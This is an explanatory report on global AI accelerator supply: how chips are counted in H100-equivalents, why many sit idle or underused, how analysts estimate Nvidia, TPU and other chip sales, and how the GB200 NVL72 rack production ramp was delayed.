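# Idle GPU Capacity, Accelerator Supply and the Pace of AI Development

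## Accelerators, racks and what counts as idle

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the parallel arithmetic that AI depends on. The world's stock of accelerators limits how large a model a company can train and how many people can then use it, so the size of that stock and how much of it is idle directly affect how fast AI can advance. A chip may be idle because it is in a warehouse for lack of electricity, because it is running but has no job, or because it has a job but spends much of its time waiting for data.

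Neural networks, the programs behind chatbots and image generators, mostly multiply large tables of numbers. An accelerator does thousands of these multiplications at a time, compared with a few on an ordinary processor. The leading examples in *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research institute Epoch AI, are Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs (graphics processing units, named for their original use in computer graphics), Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips.

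Engineers measure computing work in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of numbers with a decimal point, and FLOP/s is the number done each second. Halving the bits used to represent each number roughly doubles a chip's speed, and common formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4.

Accelerators do two kinds of work, training and inference. In training, the developer runs text or images through the model in small units called tokens and, after each batch, adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. In inference, the finished model answers requests. Passing a token forward through a model takes about two FLOP per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Training adds a backward pass, which computes how to correct each parameter and takes about four more. The timing of the work matters more than the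 amount of arithmetic when counting idle chips. A large training run keeps thousands of chips working in step for weeks, whereas inference consists of many small jobs that arrive whenever users send them.

### Counting in H100-equivalents

Epoch AI estimates that the five largest chip designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips by late 2025, but that count ignores differences in speed. The usual unit for comparison is therefore the H100-equivalent (H100e), which expresses each chip as a multiple of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. To calculate H100e for its public database, *AI Chip Sales*, Epoch AI divides a chip's peak number of dense 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is equivalent to about 2.3 H100s, so a million of them equal about 2.3 million H100e.

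The word "dense" needs care when doing this by hand. Nvidia lists the H100 at 3,958 teraFLOP/s (trillion FLOP per second) in 8-bit arithmetic, with an asterisk. A footnote in the Nvidia datasheet explains that the figure is half as high without sparsity, a technique that lets the chip skip numbers that are zero and that helps only when the zeros fall in a fixed pattern. The dense figure is therefore 1,979. For the newer GB200, Nvidia gives 720 petaFLOP/s (thousand trillion) for a rack of 72 GPUs, again with sparsity. Half of that is 360, and 360 divided by 72 is 5 petaFLOP/s, or 5,000 teraFLOP/s per GPU. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, lists the same dense number. So:

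5,000 ÷ 1,979 ≈ 2.5 H100e per GB200 GPU

Comparing the GB200's sparse speed with the H100's dense speed gives a ratio of 5 instead, as does comparing the GB200's 4-bit speed with the H100's 8-bit speed. Either mistake is easy to make because Nvidia publishes the higher figures.

The GB200 NVL72 is a rack-scale system equal to about 182 H100e. Its 72 GPUs are linked so closely that software can treat them as one machine. Each GPU can send about 900 gigabytes a second to other GPUs in the rack, compared with 50 through the network card that leads out of it. The 72 GPUs form a scale-up domain, the group within which a developer can split a model with little loss of speed. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) reports that most Blackwell GPUs ship in this form.

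H100e measures only peak 8-bit arithmetic speed. The GB300, the GB200's successor, has the same 8-bit speed and therefore the same H100e value, but SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* lists 278 gigabytes of usable memory per chip, compared with the GB200's 186, and 50% faster 4-bit arithmetic. Leaving out such differences can have a large effect. In November 2026, an analysis listed on Epoch AI's *AI chips* page put one year's growth in capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out long tasks in many steps) at 4.6 times, compared with 2.6 times for 8-bit compute.

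### Chip power, IT power and facility power

Analysts often estimate the number of chips from electricity figures, which can also mislead because they may refer to chip power, IT power or facility power. Chip power covers only the accelerators, usually at their thermal design power, which is the most they can draw for a sustained period. That is up to 700 watts for an H100 and 1,400 for a GB300. IT power covers all the computing equipment, including ordinary processors, switches and storage. Facility power adds cooling and electrical losses.

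Epoch AI estimates how GPU power relates to server, IT and facility power, using Nvidia's reference designs for GB200 systems and two surveys of data centres. At peak operation, server power is 1.53 times GPU power, IT power is 1.14 times server power, and facility power is 1.4 times IT power. A chip rated at 1,000 watts thus needs about 1,740 watts of IT power and 2,440 watts of facility power. A one-gigawatt facility can therefore power about 410,000 of these chips, rather than the million suggested by the chip's rating alone. Real sites differ from the reference design. Ritchie's *How much electricity does AI consume?* cites an International Energy Agency figure that GPUs can take 50% to 60% of a hyperscale facility's energy, while Epoch AI's multipliers imply about 40% of peak power.

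Analysts can use the same method to estimate how much power a stock of chips would need, but not how much it consumes. Epoch AI calculated that running every chip sold through 2025 at full load would take about 30 gigawatts, but this doesn't mean that 30 gigawatts of chips were switched on.

### The stages between sale and arithmetic

A chip counts as sold when its maker books the revenue. It may then go to a server assembler, a warehouse and eventually a data centre, where technicians install it, connect power and cooling, and test it. The time from sale to first useful work is the deployment lag. Sales databases do not deduct this lag. Epoch AI, for example, tries to count chips that are delivered and ready for installation, whether or not they are online. At this stage "idle" means undeployed, and the press calls such chips "dark GPUs". Singh (2026), in *What are dark GPUs*, names missing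 electricity and unfinished buildings as the main causes and cites Amazon, which stored some of its new racks in warehouses. Software cannot put chips to use while they have no power.

Once a chip is running, it is part of the installed base, and "idle" means that nobody has assigned it a job. Occupancy is the share of time that a running chip has a job. Not all operators measure it the same way. *The Missing Adapter Layer for Research Computing* (2026), a paper on university computing, defines idle capacity as machines with under 5% GPU utilisation for 30 minutes, whether or not a user has reserved them. An accountant may count the same machines as fully rented.

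The two tests diverge because a GPU can hold a job while doing little or no useful work. *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (2026) separates GPUs that have no job from those that are "execution-idle", with a program loaded but almost no computation under way. This distinction also applies to commercial fleets, but the amounts in the paper do not, because its data come from an academic cluster, where debugging and interactive sessions are common. *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters* (2026) describes related work on "ghost occupancy", in which scheduling software has allocated GPUs to jobs that produce no useful work.

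Even a busy chip runs below its peak speed. The standard measure of this in training is model FLOP utilisation, or MFU, which Google introduced with its PaLM language model. MFU is the arithmetic the model needs divided by the arithmetic the chips could have done at peak speed in the same time. Nvidia puts the arithmetic for one training sequence of Meta's Llama 3 70B model at 3.94 thousand trillion FLOP, and the H100's dense 16-bit peak at 989 trillion FLOP per second. Suppose 1,000 H100s process 100 sequences a second. They do 394 thousand trillion useful FLOP each second out of a possible 989 thousand trillion, an MFU of 40%. At this last stage, "idle" means the other 60%, even though monitoring tools would show the chips as busy.

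### The useful-compute formula

Multiplying the stages together gives the amount of arithmetic that reaches a model:

**useful compute = chips sold × share running × occupancy × MFU**

The numbers below are illustrative. The starting figure is a round number close to the real stock, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put at more than 15 million H100e in January 2026. The shares are included only to show the method.

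| Step | Share | Remaining (million H100e) | Lost at this step (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips sold | – | 20.0 | – |
| Installed and running | 0.80 | 16.0 | 4.0 |
| Assigned to a job | 0.70 | 11.2 | 4.8 |
| Useful arithmetic (MFU) | 0.35 | 3.9 | 7.3 |

A stock of 20 million therefore does the work of about 3.9 million H100s at full speed. The largest loss is the gap between peak and achieved speed, and most of that gap cannot be recovered, so the missing 16 million should not be called waste.

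A chip reaches its peak speed only if every arithmetic unit has numbers to multiply at every instant. Those numbers have to come from memory, which is slower. A GB200 GPU can do 5,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second but read only 8 trillion bytes, which is 625 operations for each byte. When a model writes a reply for a single user, the chip must read every parameter it uses (one byte each, in 8-bit form) to do two operations with it, so it runs at about 0.3% of its peak. Serving about 300 users together removes this limit because each read is shared among all of them, but every user's text also takes up memory, and larger groups mean slower replies. A company that sells fast answers therefore accepts low utilisation. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) models this trade-off, including the limits set by arithmetic, memory bandwidth, network bandwidth and latency.

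Training comes closer to the peak because the chips process many tokens together, but it still falls well short. Thousands of chips must exchange results at every step, and some wait while others finish. Developers also save memory by discarding intermediate results and computing them again later. The chip does that work at full speed, but MFU doesn't count it, as the supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood notes. He says Meta reported an MFU of 38% to 43% for Llama 3.1. If every job in the illustration reached 43%, useful compute would rise from 3.9 to 4.8 million H100e, recovering 0.9 million of the 7.3 million lost at this step. That estimate is probably generous, because so much of the world's computing is inference.

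In the formula, MFU has to cover all the time that a job holds its chips, and only that time. If an analyst takes a utilisation figure averaged over a whole cluster, including unassigned chips, and multiplies it by occupancy, they subtract the same idle hours twice. The opposite error is to calculate MFU from the time of a typical training step, as Nvidia's recipe does, without counting the hours that a job spends loading data or recovering from a crash.

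H100e is also based on 8-bit speed, while developers have often quoted MFU against the 16-bit peak, which is half as high. The training run above that scored 40% would score 20% against the 8-bit peak. Either basis works if the answer states which one it uses. With a 16-bit MFU, the 3.9 million figure means H100s running at full 16-bit speed.

The share running should also be measured by computing power rather than by number of chips, because the chips that don't yet have a building to run in tend to be the newest. If eight H100s are running and two GB200 GPUs are in a warehouse, 80% of the chips are running, but they have only about 61% of the total computing power.

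### How chips can be sold out and idle

"GPUs are sold out" means that every chip the makers can ship has a buyer, or that every chip a cloud company rents out has a tenant. Leaders at most of the major AI companies have said publicly that they want more chips than they can get. "Most GPUs sit idle" is about how the chips are used, so both statements can be true. In the illustration, all 20 million H100e have owners, yet 80% of the possible arithmetic never happens. Undeployed and unassigned chips account for only 8.8 million, or 44%, so "most" is accurate only if "idle" also includes the losses inside running jobs.

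Idle chips mostly cannot relieve the shortage. A rack still waiting for electricity cannot serve customers, and a GPU reserved by one team is unavailable to others even when it sits idle overnight. Large jobs also need many chips at once, close together. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026) reports the effect in one shared cluster over ten days, where jobs that requested more than one GPU waited a median of two days to start while GPU compute utilisation averaged 29%. A study of the Chinese company Alibaba's clusters, summarised in *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters*, found similar causes. The clusters had plenty of idle GPUs in total, but these were scattered across machines, lacked CPUs to go with them, were too far apart on the network or were reserved.

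## Counting the accelerators sold

The formula for useful compute starts with the number of chips sold, which most chip designers don't publish. They do report revenue every quarter, so analysts use it to estimate how many chips were sold. Epoch AI does this in its *AI Chip Sales* database for Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and two Chinese designers, Huawei and Cambricon.

### From revenue to chips

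Nvidia sells most of the world's AI compute and is the best documented of the sellers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* starts its estimate with Nvidia's Data Center revenue, which covers everything the company sells for data centres. It subtracts networking (the cables and switches that connect chips), leaving what Nvidia calls Compute, which has made up 80% to 85% of the total in recent years. It also subtracts the few percent of Compute that comes from software and cloud services.

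The next step is to split the remaining money between chip generations. Nvidia doesn't regularly publish this breakdown, but its executives give many details on earnings calls, such as that Blackwell made up nearly 70% of data-centre compute revenue in the quarter to April 2025. Epoch AI then divides each generation's revenue by an average price to get a number of chips, and multiplies that by the chip's H100e value. The resulting table, reproduced in Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production*, includes an estimate that Nvidia sold 215,200 A100s (the H100's predecessor) in the third quarter of 2022. Each is worth about 0.32 H100e, so the total is about 68,000 H100e. The number sold could range from roughly 166,000 to 279,000, so the last few digits of 215,200 aren't meaningful. Epoch AI keeps them because unrounded figures add up more accurately.

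Price is the weakest step in the estimate because large customers get discounts, and a reported price may be for a GPU alone or for its share of a complete server. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2024 that a standalone Blackwell GPU would cost $30,000 to $40,000. For a full GB200 rack, SemiAnalysis estimates $44,000 to $49,000 per GPU, and the bank HSBC estimates $36,000. Some of the rack price is for networking, which Nvidia books separately, and some may go to the companies that assemble the servers. Epoch AI estimates $33,000 to $42,000 for the GB200 and $38,000 to $49,000 for the GB300.

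Huang also disclosed figures that can be used to check the results. Through October 2025, Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper GPUs and the equivalent of 3 million Blackwell GPUs, excluding China. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million, so its Blackwell count is about 15% too low. Epoch AI may have assumed slightly high prices or assigned too much of the revenue to Hopper. It leaves the difference unresolved, which seems reasonable for a model of this kind, but a 15% error for the best-documented designer suggests larger errors for other designers.

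### Nvidia's latest quarter, worked through

Nvidia's most recent results cover the three months to 25 October 2026. Data Center revenue was $107.6 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026), up from the $89.0 billion Nvidia (2026) reported for the previous quarter. The new results also include $106 billion for the "Compute & Networking" segment. That figure includes networking revenue, which the method has to remove, so it is not the same as Compute revenue.

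The same quarter a year earlier provides a reasonable figure for Compute's share. Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Q3 stellar as data center revenue up 66%* records that Compute then brought in $43.03 billion of $51.21 billion, or 84%. Networking revenue was growing much faster than Compute revenue at the time (162% against 56%), so the example below uses 82%. It also subtracts nearly $20 billion for Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, which had its first quarter of production shipments, and treats the rest as GB300s at $43,000 each, near the middle of Epoch AI's range.

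| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Data Center revenue without Rubin | $107.6bn − $20bn | $87.6 billion |
| Compute only | × 0.82 | $71.8 billion |
| Hardware only | × 0.97 | $69.7 billion |
| Number of GPUs | ÷ $43,000 | 1.62 million |
| H100-equivalents | × 2.5 | 4.1 million |

The estimate rises to 4.6 million H100e at $38,000 per GPU and falls to 3.6 million at $49,000. Lowering the Compute share from 82% to 80% changes it by only about 2%. Most of the effort should therefore go into estimating the price, which may have changed since Epoch AI set its range. The $87.6 billion also includes some processors that Nvidia sells without GPUs, so the count is probably a little high.

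Rubin is harder to convert because its average price is not yet well established. If it offers the same 8-bit speed per dollar as Blackwell, it adds about 0.9 million H100e, for a total of 5 million. If it offers twice as much, the total is close to 6 million. Some improvement is likely, since the GB200 has 2.5 times the H100's speed for roughly 1.5 times the price.

### Thinner evidence for the other designers

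Google designs its TPUs but buys them through Broadcom, a chip company that arranges their manufacture. Broadcom reports its AI semiconductor revenue, and its executives have said that custom accelerators make up 65% to 70% of it. Revenue from custom accelerators came to about $13 billion for 2025, and Epoch AI attributes roughly $12 billion or more of that to Google.

TPUs have no public price, so Epoch AI estimates one from the cost of the processor die, high-bandwidth memory, advanced packaging and supporting hardware, plus Broadcom's profit. With a gross margin of 60%, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500. The median estimate for a TPUv7 is $12,000. One semiconductor research firm estimated $8,000, and at that price the same spending would buy 50% more chips.

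The mix of TPU versions matters even more. In January 2026 Epoch AI revised its estimate of how quickly production moves from one version to the next. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records that this revision and a change to the assumed margins for Broadcom raised the estimated number of TPUs by about 5% and their estimated total computing power by 36%.

Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equal to 2 million H100e. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* page, that was about 65% more chips and 100% more computing power than in the previous quarter. Computing power grew more than the chip count because newer TPUs are faster, which raised the average from about 2.1 H100e per chip to 2.5. Broadcom's revenue has become harder to attribute. The company now supplies TPUs for Anthropic as well as Google, and custom chips for OpenAI and Meta, according to Constellation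 Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*.

Indirect estimates can be far off, as one of Amazon's Trainium2 chips was. Epoch AI had used satellite images and company statements to count about a million of the chips at two large Amazon sites. It scaled that count up using its best guess of the sites' share of all Trainium2 chips, and estimated a total of 2.5 million. In February 2026 Amazon disclosed that it had 1.4 million. A Trainium2 is worth about two-thirds of an H100, so the correction lowered the estimate by around 0.7 million H100e. The disclosed number is also ambiguous, because Amazon said the chips had "landed", which could mean delivered or operating.

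AMD reports revenue from AI GPUs and server processors together. The company said its AI GPUs earned more than $5 billion in 2024, but for the second quarter of 2025, Epoch AI had to assume that they made up 25% to 40% of the division's $3.24 billion in revenue. Converting that wide range into a number of GPUs sold requires a further assumption about price.

For Huawei, Epoch AI combines other analysts' conflicting counts. SemiAnalysis projected about 805,000 Ascend chips for 2025 and the research firm Bernstein projected 700,000, while the US Commerce Department said 200,000. Epoch AI uses 800,000, which it converts to 530,000 H100e with a 90% range of 450,000 to 620,000. That range excludes the Commerce Department's number. Epoch AI suspects that the department counted only chips made wholly within China, which would explain the gap, but readers who are less sure of that would need a wider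 range.

Cambricon's sales are the easiest to count because the company publishes unit figures. It sold about 110,000 of its main AI chip in 2025. At 0.26 H100e per chip, that is about 29,000 H100e, one of the smallest contributions to the total.

Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* gives sales by designer for the last quarter of 2025, in the same unit:

| Designer | H100e sold, Q4 2025 | Main evidence |
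|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,960,000 | Reported revenue and average prices |
| Google | 976,000 | Broadcom's revenue and a cost model |
| AMD | 226,000 | Partial revenue disclosures |
| Amazon | 221,000 | A disclosed total, spread over time |
| Huawei | 132,000 | Other analysts' counts |

These add up to about 4.5 million. Most of Epoch AI's 90% ranges span a factor of about two, or roughly 1.5 on either side of the median. The ranges cover only the chips in the database, which leaves out Meta's and Microsoft's own chips, Intel's Gaudi and chips from start-ups such as Cerebras. Epoch AI thinks that together these amount to less than 10% of the world's AI computing power.

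### Totals and growth rates

*Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (The Decoder, 2026) reports that Epoch AI's first release, on 8 January 2026, put the total at more than 15 million H100e. The later figure for all chips sold by the end of 2025 is about 20 million H100e, more than 10 million of it sold that year. The figures differ mostly because the Nvidia revenue data available in January ended in October 2025, and the last quarter of the year added about 4.5 million. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, an Epoch AI essay, assumes a one-quarter lag between sale and operation and estimates that about 16 million H100e were running at the end of the year.

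Epoch AI updated the database on 24 November 2026. If quarterly sales started at 4.5 million H100e and grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, they reached about 5.7, 7.1 and 9.0 million in the first three quarters of 2026. That brings the total to around 42 million by the end of September. This total is extrapolated from the database's growth rate, but it is plausible, because Nvidia's 5 to 6 million in the worked example and the 2 million from TPUs already add up to 7 to 8 million for roughly the same quarter, before counting other designers.

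Epoch AI's published estimate of the growth rate of global AI computing capacity has changed. In early 2026 it was 3.3 times a year, or a doubling every seven months. Emberson obtained this figure in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* by fitting a trend to quarterly sales since 2022. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) gives a 90% range of 2.7 to 4.1 times. In October 2026 Epoch AI published a rate of about 2.5 times a year, or a doubling every nine months, fitted to sales since 2024.

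Read one after the other, the two headlines suggest that growth slowed during 2026, but most of the change comes from the starting date. Quarterly sales grew roughly sixfold in 2023, when companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. One year of sixfold growth followed by two years at 2.5 times averages 3.3 times a year:

(6 × 2.5 × 2.5)^(1/3) ≈ 3.3

The older rate therefore mixed an exceptional year with two more ordinary ones, and the newer rate is the better basis for a projection. Epoch AI also sees signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had booked no Rubin revenue by July 2026 but then booked nearly $20 billion in one quarter. This supports the lull explanation, although one quarter is not enough to confirm it.

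Both rates describe the computing power sold each quarter. The accumulated stock grows at a different rate. If sales had stayed flat at 4.5 million H100e a quarter throughout 2026, the stock would still have nearly doubled, from 20 million to 38 million. In the extrapolation above, where sales keep growing 2.5 times a year, the stock grows about 2.7 times in 2026 because it is still catching up with the earlier surge in sales. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* gives a doubling time of ten months for installed Nvidia chips alone. That figure describes a stock, so it cannot be used to check the nine-month doubling time for sales.

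### Capacity for agentic inference

All these figures count 8-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, published in November 2026, compares chips on memory and communication between chips as well as on FLOP/s. By this measure, capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6 times in a year, compared with 2.6 times for 8-bit compute.

Agents rely heavily on memory. An agent fixing a large program, for example, may call the model hundreds of times, and each call repeats most of the text from the call before. To avoid recomputing everything, the system saves the model's intermediate results in a key-value cache. The cache takes up high-bandwidth memory, grows with the length of the text, and has to be on the right chip when the next call arrives. Managing these caches involves work that more FLOP/s would not help with. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX InferenceXv3* describes how operators must move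 caches quickly between machines, send each conversation to a chip that already holds its cache, and shift whatever doesn't fit into slower memory.

Each unit of 8-bit compute could do almost 1.8 times as much agentic work as a year before (4.6 divided by 2.6). Changes in the hardware make this believable. From the H100 to the GB300, memory grew about 3.5 times, from 80 to 278 gigabytes, while 8-bit speed grew 2.5 times. Blackwell racks also link 72 GPUs closely, compared with eight in a typical H100 server.

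The 4.6 figure still depends on the kind of work Epoch AI assumed, because long agentic tasks, short chatbot replies and training runs put different demands on the same chip. Growth in arithmetic is the better guide to the size of a future training run, but it is probably too low as a guide to how many agents the world's chips can run at once.

### Ways a count goes wrong

The most serious counting mistake comes from the word "GPU", which can mean either a package or a die. A Blackwell GPU is usually counted as one package, which contains two processor dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic. Huang's slide on Nvidia's shipments through October 2025 showed 6 million Blackwell GPUs because he counted each die. That is 3 million packages. At 2.5 H100e per package, they equal 7.5 million H100e, but someone who read the slide as 6 million packages would get 15 million.

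Other counts also confuse dies with packages. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), an index from an investment firm, says it counts Blackwell by "GPU dies" but in the same sentence counts an NVL72 rack as 72 GPUs. The rack has 144 dies, so the index is counting packages. A quick way to catch the error is to compare a result with the world total. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* lists 1.9 million GB200 and 1.5 million GB300 GPUs in existence by the end of 2025, which it says is about 40% of global supply. At 2.5 H100e each, these 3.4 million GPUs equal 8.5 million H100e, or 42% of the world total of 20 million, so they must be packages. Counting the dies and giving each the value of a whole package would raise the two products' share to 85%.

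Epoch AI doesn't subtract retired chips from its total, even though it estimates that chips typically last only three to six years. This has a limited effect because the stock has grown so fast that old chips are a small part of it. Fewer than 10 million of the extrapolated 42 million H100e date from before 2025. Removing all of them would lower the total by less than a quarter, and most are probably still running.

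Adding up known data centres gives much too low a total. The dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covered an estimated 10% to 20% of existing capacity. Coverage has since improved, and by September 2026 the 86 sites in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* collection held 44% of global AI compute. However, scaling up from known sites to account for missing ones led Epoch AI to overestimate the number of Trainium2 chips. Site data work better as a minimum for the true total.

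### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI's latest estimate is that the five hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. This estimate is based on the sales estimates, so it includes their errors and adds some of its own. Nvidia has said that about half of its data-centre revenue comes from its largest cloud customers. Epoch AI divides that revenue between companies using analysts' reports and each company's capital spending, as described in the ownership database's documentation, also titled *Methodology*. Google and Amazon also get all of their own custom chips, which is why the hyperscalers' share of total compute is higher than their share of Nvidia's sales.

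That share may not rise much further. In the quarter to October 2026, customers that Nvidia classes as hyperscale bought $60.1 billion of its data-centre products, or 56%. Their purchases had grown 71% in a year, while those of all other data-centre customers had grown 195%. Those rates imply that the hyperscale share was about 69% a year earlier. Nvidia's category may include more companies than Epoch AI's five, so the levels aren't directly comparable, but the decline is clear. Google's growing TPU purchases raise the hyperscalers' share, except where the chips go to outside buyers such as Anthropic. The hyperscalers also rent out much of what they own, so ownership differs from use.

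The chips are about as concentrated geographically. Epoch AI estimates from customs records and domestic production data that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made there. Smuggling makes the Chinese share less certain than the American one. Epoch AI found a pattern in 2024–25 trade data consistent with more than $3 billion of chips entering China through Malaysia.

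## The production ramp of the GB200 NVL72 and its successors

Most Blackwell GPUs count as sold before other companies build them into racks, test the racks and ship them. In early 2025 this work delayed Nvidia's newest hardware by months, and forecasts that ignored it were far too high.

### From eight GPUs to 72

A GB200 NVL72 rack has 72 GPUs and 36 ordinary processors called Grace CPUs. Two GPUs and one CPU share a circuit board called Bianca. Each compute tray holds two of these boards, so the rack has 18 compute trays. Other trays hold the switch chips for NVLink, Nvidia's own connection between GPUs. Nvidia says these links have a total capacity of 130 terabytes a second, counting both directions.

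The GB200 NVL72 rack replaced a server in which NVLink connected only eight GPUs. The prices below come from Wccftech, a hardware news site. It calls the cheaper system an "H100 rack", but at $190,000 that system must be a single eight-GPU server.

| | Eight-GPU H100 server | GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs joined by NVLink | 8 | 72 |
| H100-equivalents | 8 | 182 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 0.64 terabytes | 13.4 terabytes |
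| Maximum GPU power | 5.6 kW | 86 kW |
| Price | about $190,000 | about $3.1 million |

The rack costs 16 times as much as an H100 server and has 23 times the 8-bit speed, so the price per H100e falls from about $24,000 to $17,000. Nvidia claims much larger gains. Its figure of 30 times the inference performance of H100 servers is for a case that suits the rack very well, in which a large model must produce each token within 50 milliseconds and the H100 servers exchange data over an ordinary cluster network. For training, Nvidia claims a fourfold gain between two clusters of about 32,800 GPUs each. Peak 8-bit speed accounts for a factor of only 2.5, so the rest must come from other improvements, such as the faster links.

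SemiAnalysis estimates that a GB200 NVL72 draws up to 6.3 kW for each compute tray and 123.6 kW for the whole rack, including losses in the rack's power supplies. Morgan Stanley lists 1,200 watts for each GB200 GPU, in figures reported by LongPort's *Morgan Stanley*. Multiplying that by 72 GPUs and by 1.53, Epoch AI's ratio of server power to GPU power, gives 132 kW for the rack. A range of 120 to 140 kW is therefore reasonable.

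*Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026) describes the GB200 NVL72 as the first widely deployed rack-scale system to exceed 100 kW per rack. The chips need liquid cooling at this density, and many data centres weren't ready for it. Nvidia also sold a version that spreads the 72 GPUs over two linked racks of 36, which are easier to cool. Some shipment forecasts count these half-size racks together with full ones, which makes it harder to convert the forecasts into numbers of GPUs.

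### Why racks take longer than chips

A chip maker can test each GPU separately and sell the ones that pass. A rack maker needs 72 working GPUs, as well as working CPUs, switches, cables, pipes and power supplies, all in the same cabinet. Suppose each compute tray has a 98% chance of passing its first test. The chance that all 18 pass is then:

0.98^18 ≈ 0.70

If 2% of trays were faulty, about 30% of racks would need a repair before shipping. These percentages are invented for illustration, but faults generally affect a larger share of racks than of trays. A bad connection can hold up all 72 GPUs in an NVL72, compared with eight in an eight-GPU server.

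Testing also takes place in stages. ASUS (2026), a Taiwanese company that builds the racks, says it checks individual nodes and then the complete rack, which it puts through power cycling, stress tests and Nvidia's diagnostics. It also runs the equipment under power for an extended period to monitor its temperature and stability. ASUS describes these steps to advertise its reliability, but they show why racks aren't ready as soon as the GPUs arrive.

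Factory tests cannot catch everything, because the rack still has to be connected to a building's cooling system. Plumbing and water pressure vary between data centres, so a joint that held in the factory may leak on site.

### The faults and their repair

Blackwell's first serious fault was in the chip package. TSMC joins the GPU's two dies with small silicon bridges, and in mid-2024 too few of the finished packages worked. Analysts suspected that the package was warping because its materials expand by different amounts when heated. Nvidia told investors in August 2024 that it had changed the chip's mask, the template used to print its circuits, to improve the yield. Chu and colleagues report that Nvidia has added a stiffener to the package for Rubin, the next generation, to prevent warping.

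Reports of overheating came next. TweakTown, another hardware site, reported that Foxconn, the main assembler, would not start shipping racks until the end of the third quarter of 2024, and that the problem should be solved within two or three months. The fix took much longer. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GB200 production ramps up after suppliers tackle AI server overheating* (2025), citing the *Financial Times*, says Foxconn, Inventec, Dell and Wistron spent several months on overheating and other problems before production could accelerate. The suppliers credited "a series of breakthroughs". An analyst quoted in the article blamed Nvidia for giving them too little time to prepare.

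Coolant leaks were harder to eliminate. Most occurred at the quick-connect fittings, which let a technician detach a tray without draining the system. Tom's Hardware's *Large-scale shipments of Nvidia GB300 servers tipped to start in September* (2025), citing the Taiwanese trade paper DigiTimes, reported that fittings leaked in data centres even after passing factory stress tests. In response, operators tested more for leaks and shut down only the affected part of a system. This let them keep deploying racks, but it took a lot of labour and had not removed the cause of the leaks by mid-2025.

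The suppliers were also fixing software bugs and faulty connections between chips. The *Financial Times*' sources attributed both to the difficulty of synchronising so many processors. One engineer said his company had found connection problems in its own tests in early 2025 and worked with Nvidia and other suppliers to solve them. These fixes were enough to start volume production, but cables remained the main point of failure when assembling both GB200 and GB300 trays. Rubin's compute tray therefore has no internal cables. Its modules plug into a central circuit board, which Nvidia's Jensen Huang said cut a tray's assembly time from two hours to five minutes.

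### Counting the GB200 racks

In November 2024 Nvidia said Blackwell was in full production and would start shipping by January, according to CRN's *Nvidia*, a report on its earnings call. A few weeks later, the market research firm TrendForce pushed back the expected ramp of GB200 racks to the second and third quarters of 2025, blaming the high-speed links and the cooling, in *NVIDIA GB200 Racks May Delay in Shipment(4Q24 and 1Q25)* (2024). This forecast was about right. TrendForce later found that shipments had grown gradually from the second quarter, as reported in DQ India's *Blackwell to account for over 80% of NVIDIA's high-end GPU shipments* (2025).

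The most quoted count of early GB200 NVL72 racks is weakly sourced. TweakTown's *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72 AI server shipments* (2025) reports that about 1,000 racks shipped in the first quarter of 2025 and 1,500 in April, of which Foxconn shipped 1,000. The numbers come from a post by an X user who attributed them to an unnamed US brokerage. They cover three Taiwanese manufacturers and, according to TweakTown, exclude racks from Dell, HP and Supermicro.

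A statement from Nvidia a few weeks later suggested a much faster ramp, with large cloud companies deploying nearly 1,000 racks, or 72,000 GPUs, a week, according to DIGITIMES. CIO Dive describes this as the average for the quarter to April 2025, but Nvidia's revenue makes that unlikely. Nvidia took in $44.1 billion that quarter. If about 90% came from data centres, 85% of that from Compute, and 70% of Compute from Blackwell, then Blackwell earned about $23.6 billion. At $37,500 per GPU, the middle of Epoch AI's price range, that is about 630,000 GPUs, or 48,000 a week. The 72,000 figure is more plausible as a rate reached near the end of the quarter.

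Still, 630,000 GPUs would fill about 8,700 racks, and the brokerage counted only 2,500 in the first four months of the year. Some of the GPUs went into eight-GPU servers, and the brokerage probably missed some racks. But the gap is so wide that many GPUs were probably in partly built racks, sold by Nvidia but not yet usable.

The best estimate found for all of 2025 is Morgan Stanley's 27,300 GB200 and GB300 racks, reported in Wallstreetcn's *NVIDIA GB200/300 NVL72 rack monthly shipment statistics, expected to triple next year?* (2025). The bank made this estimate in December, when most of the year's racks had already shipped, lowering it slightly from 28,000. It estimated November's output at about 5,500 racks, 29% more than in October.

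27,300 racks × 72 ≈ 1.97 million GPUs

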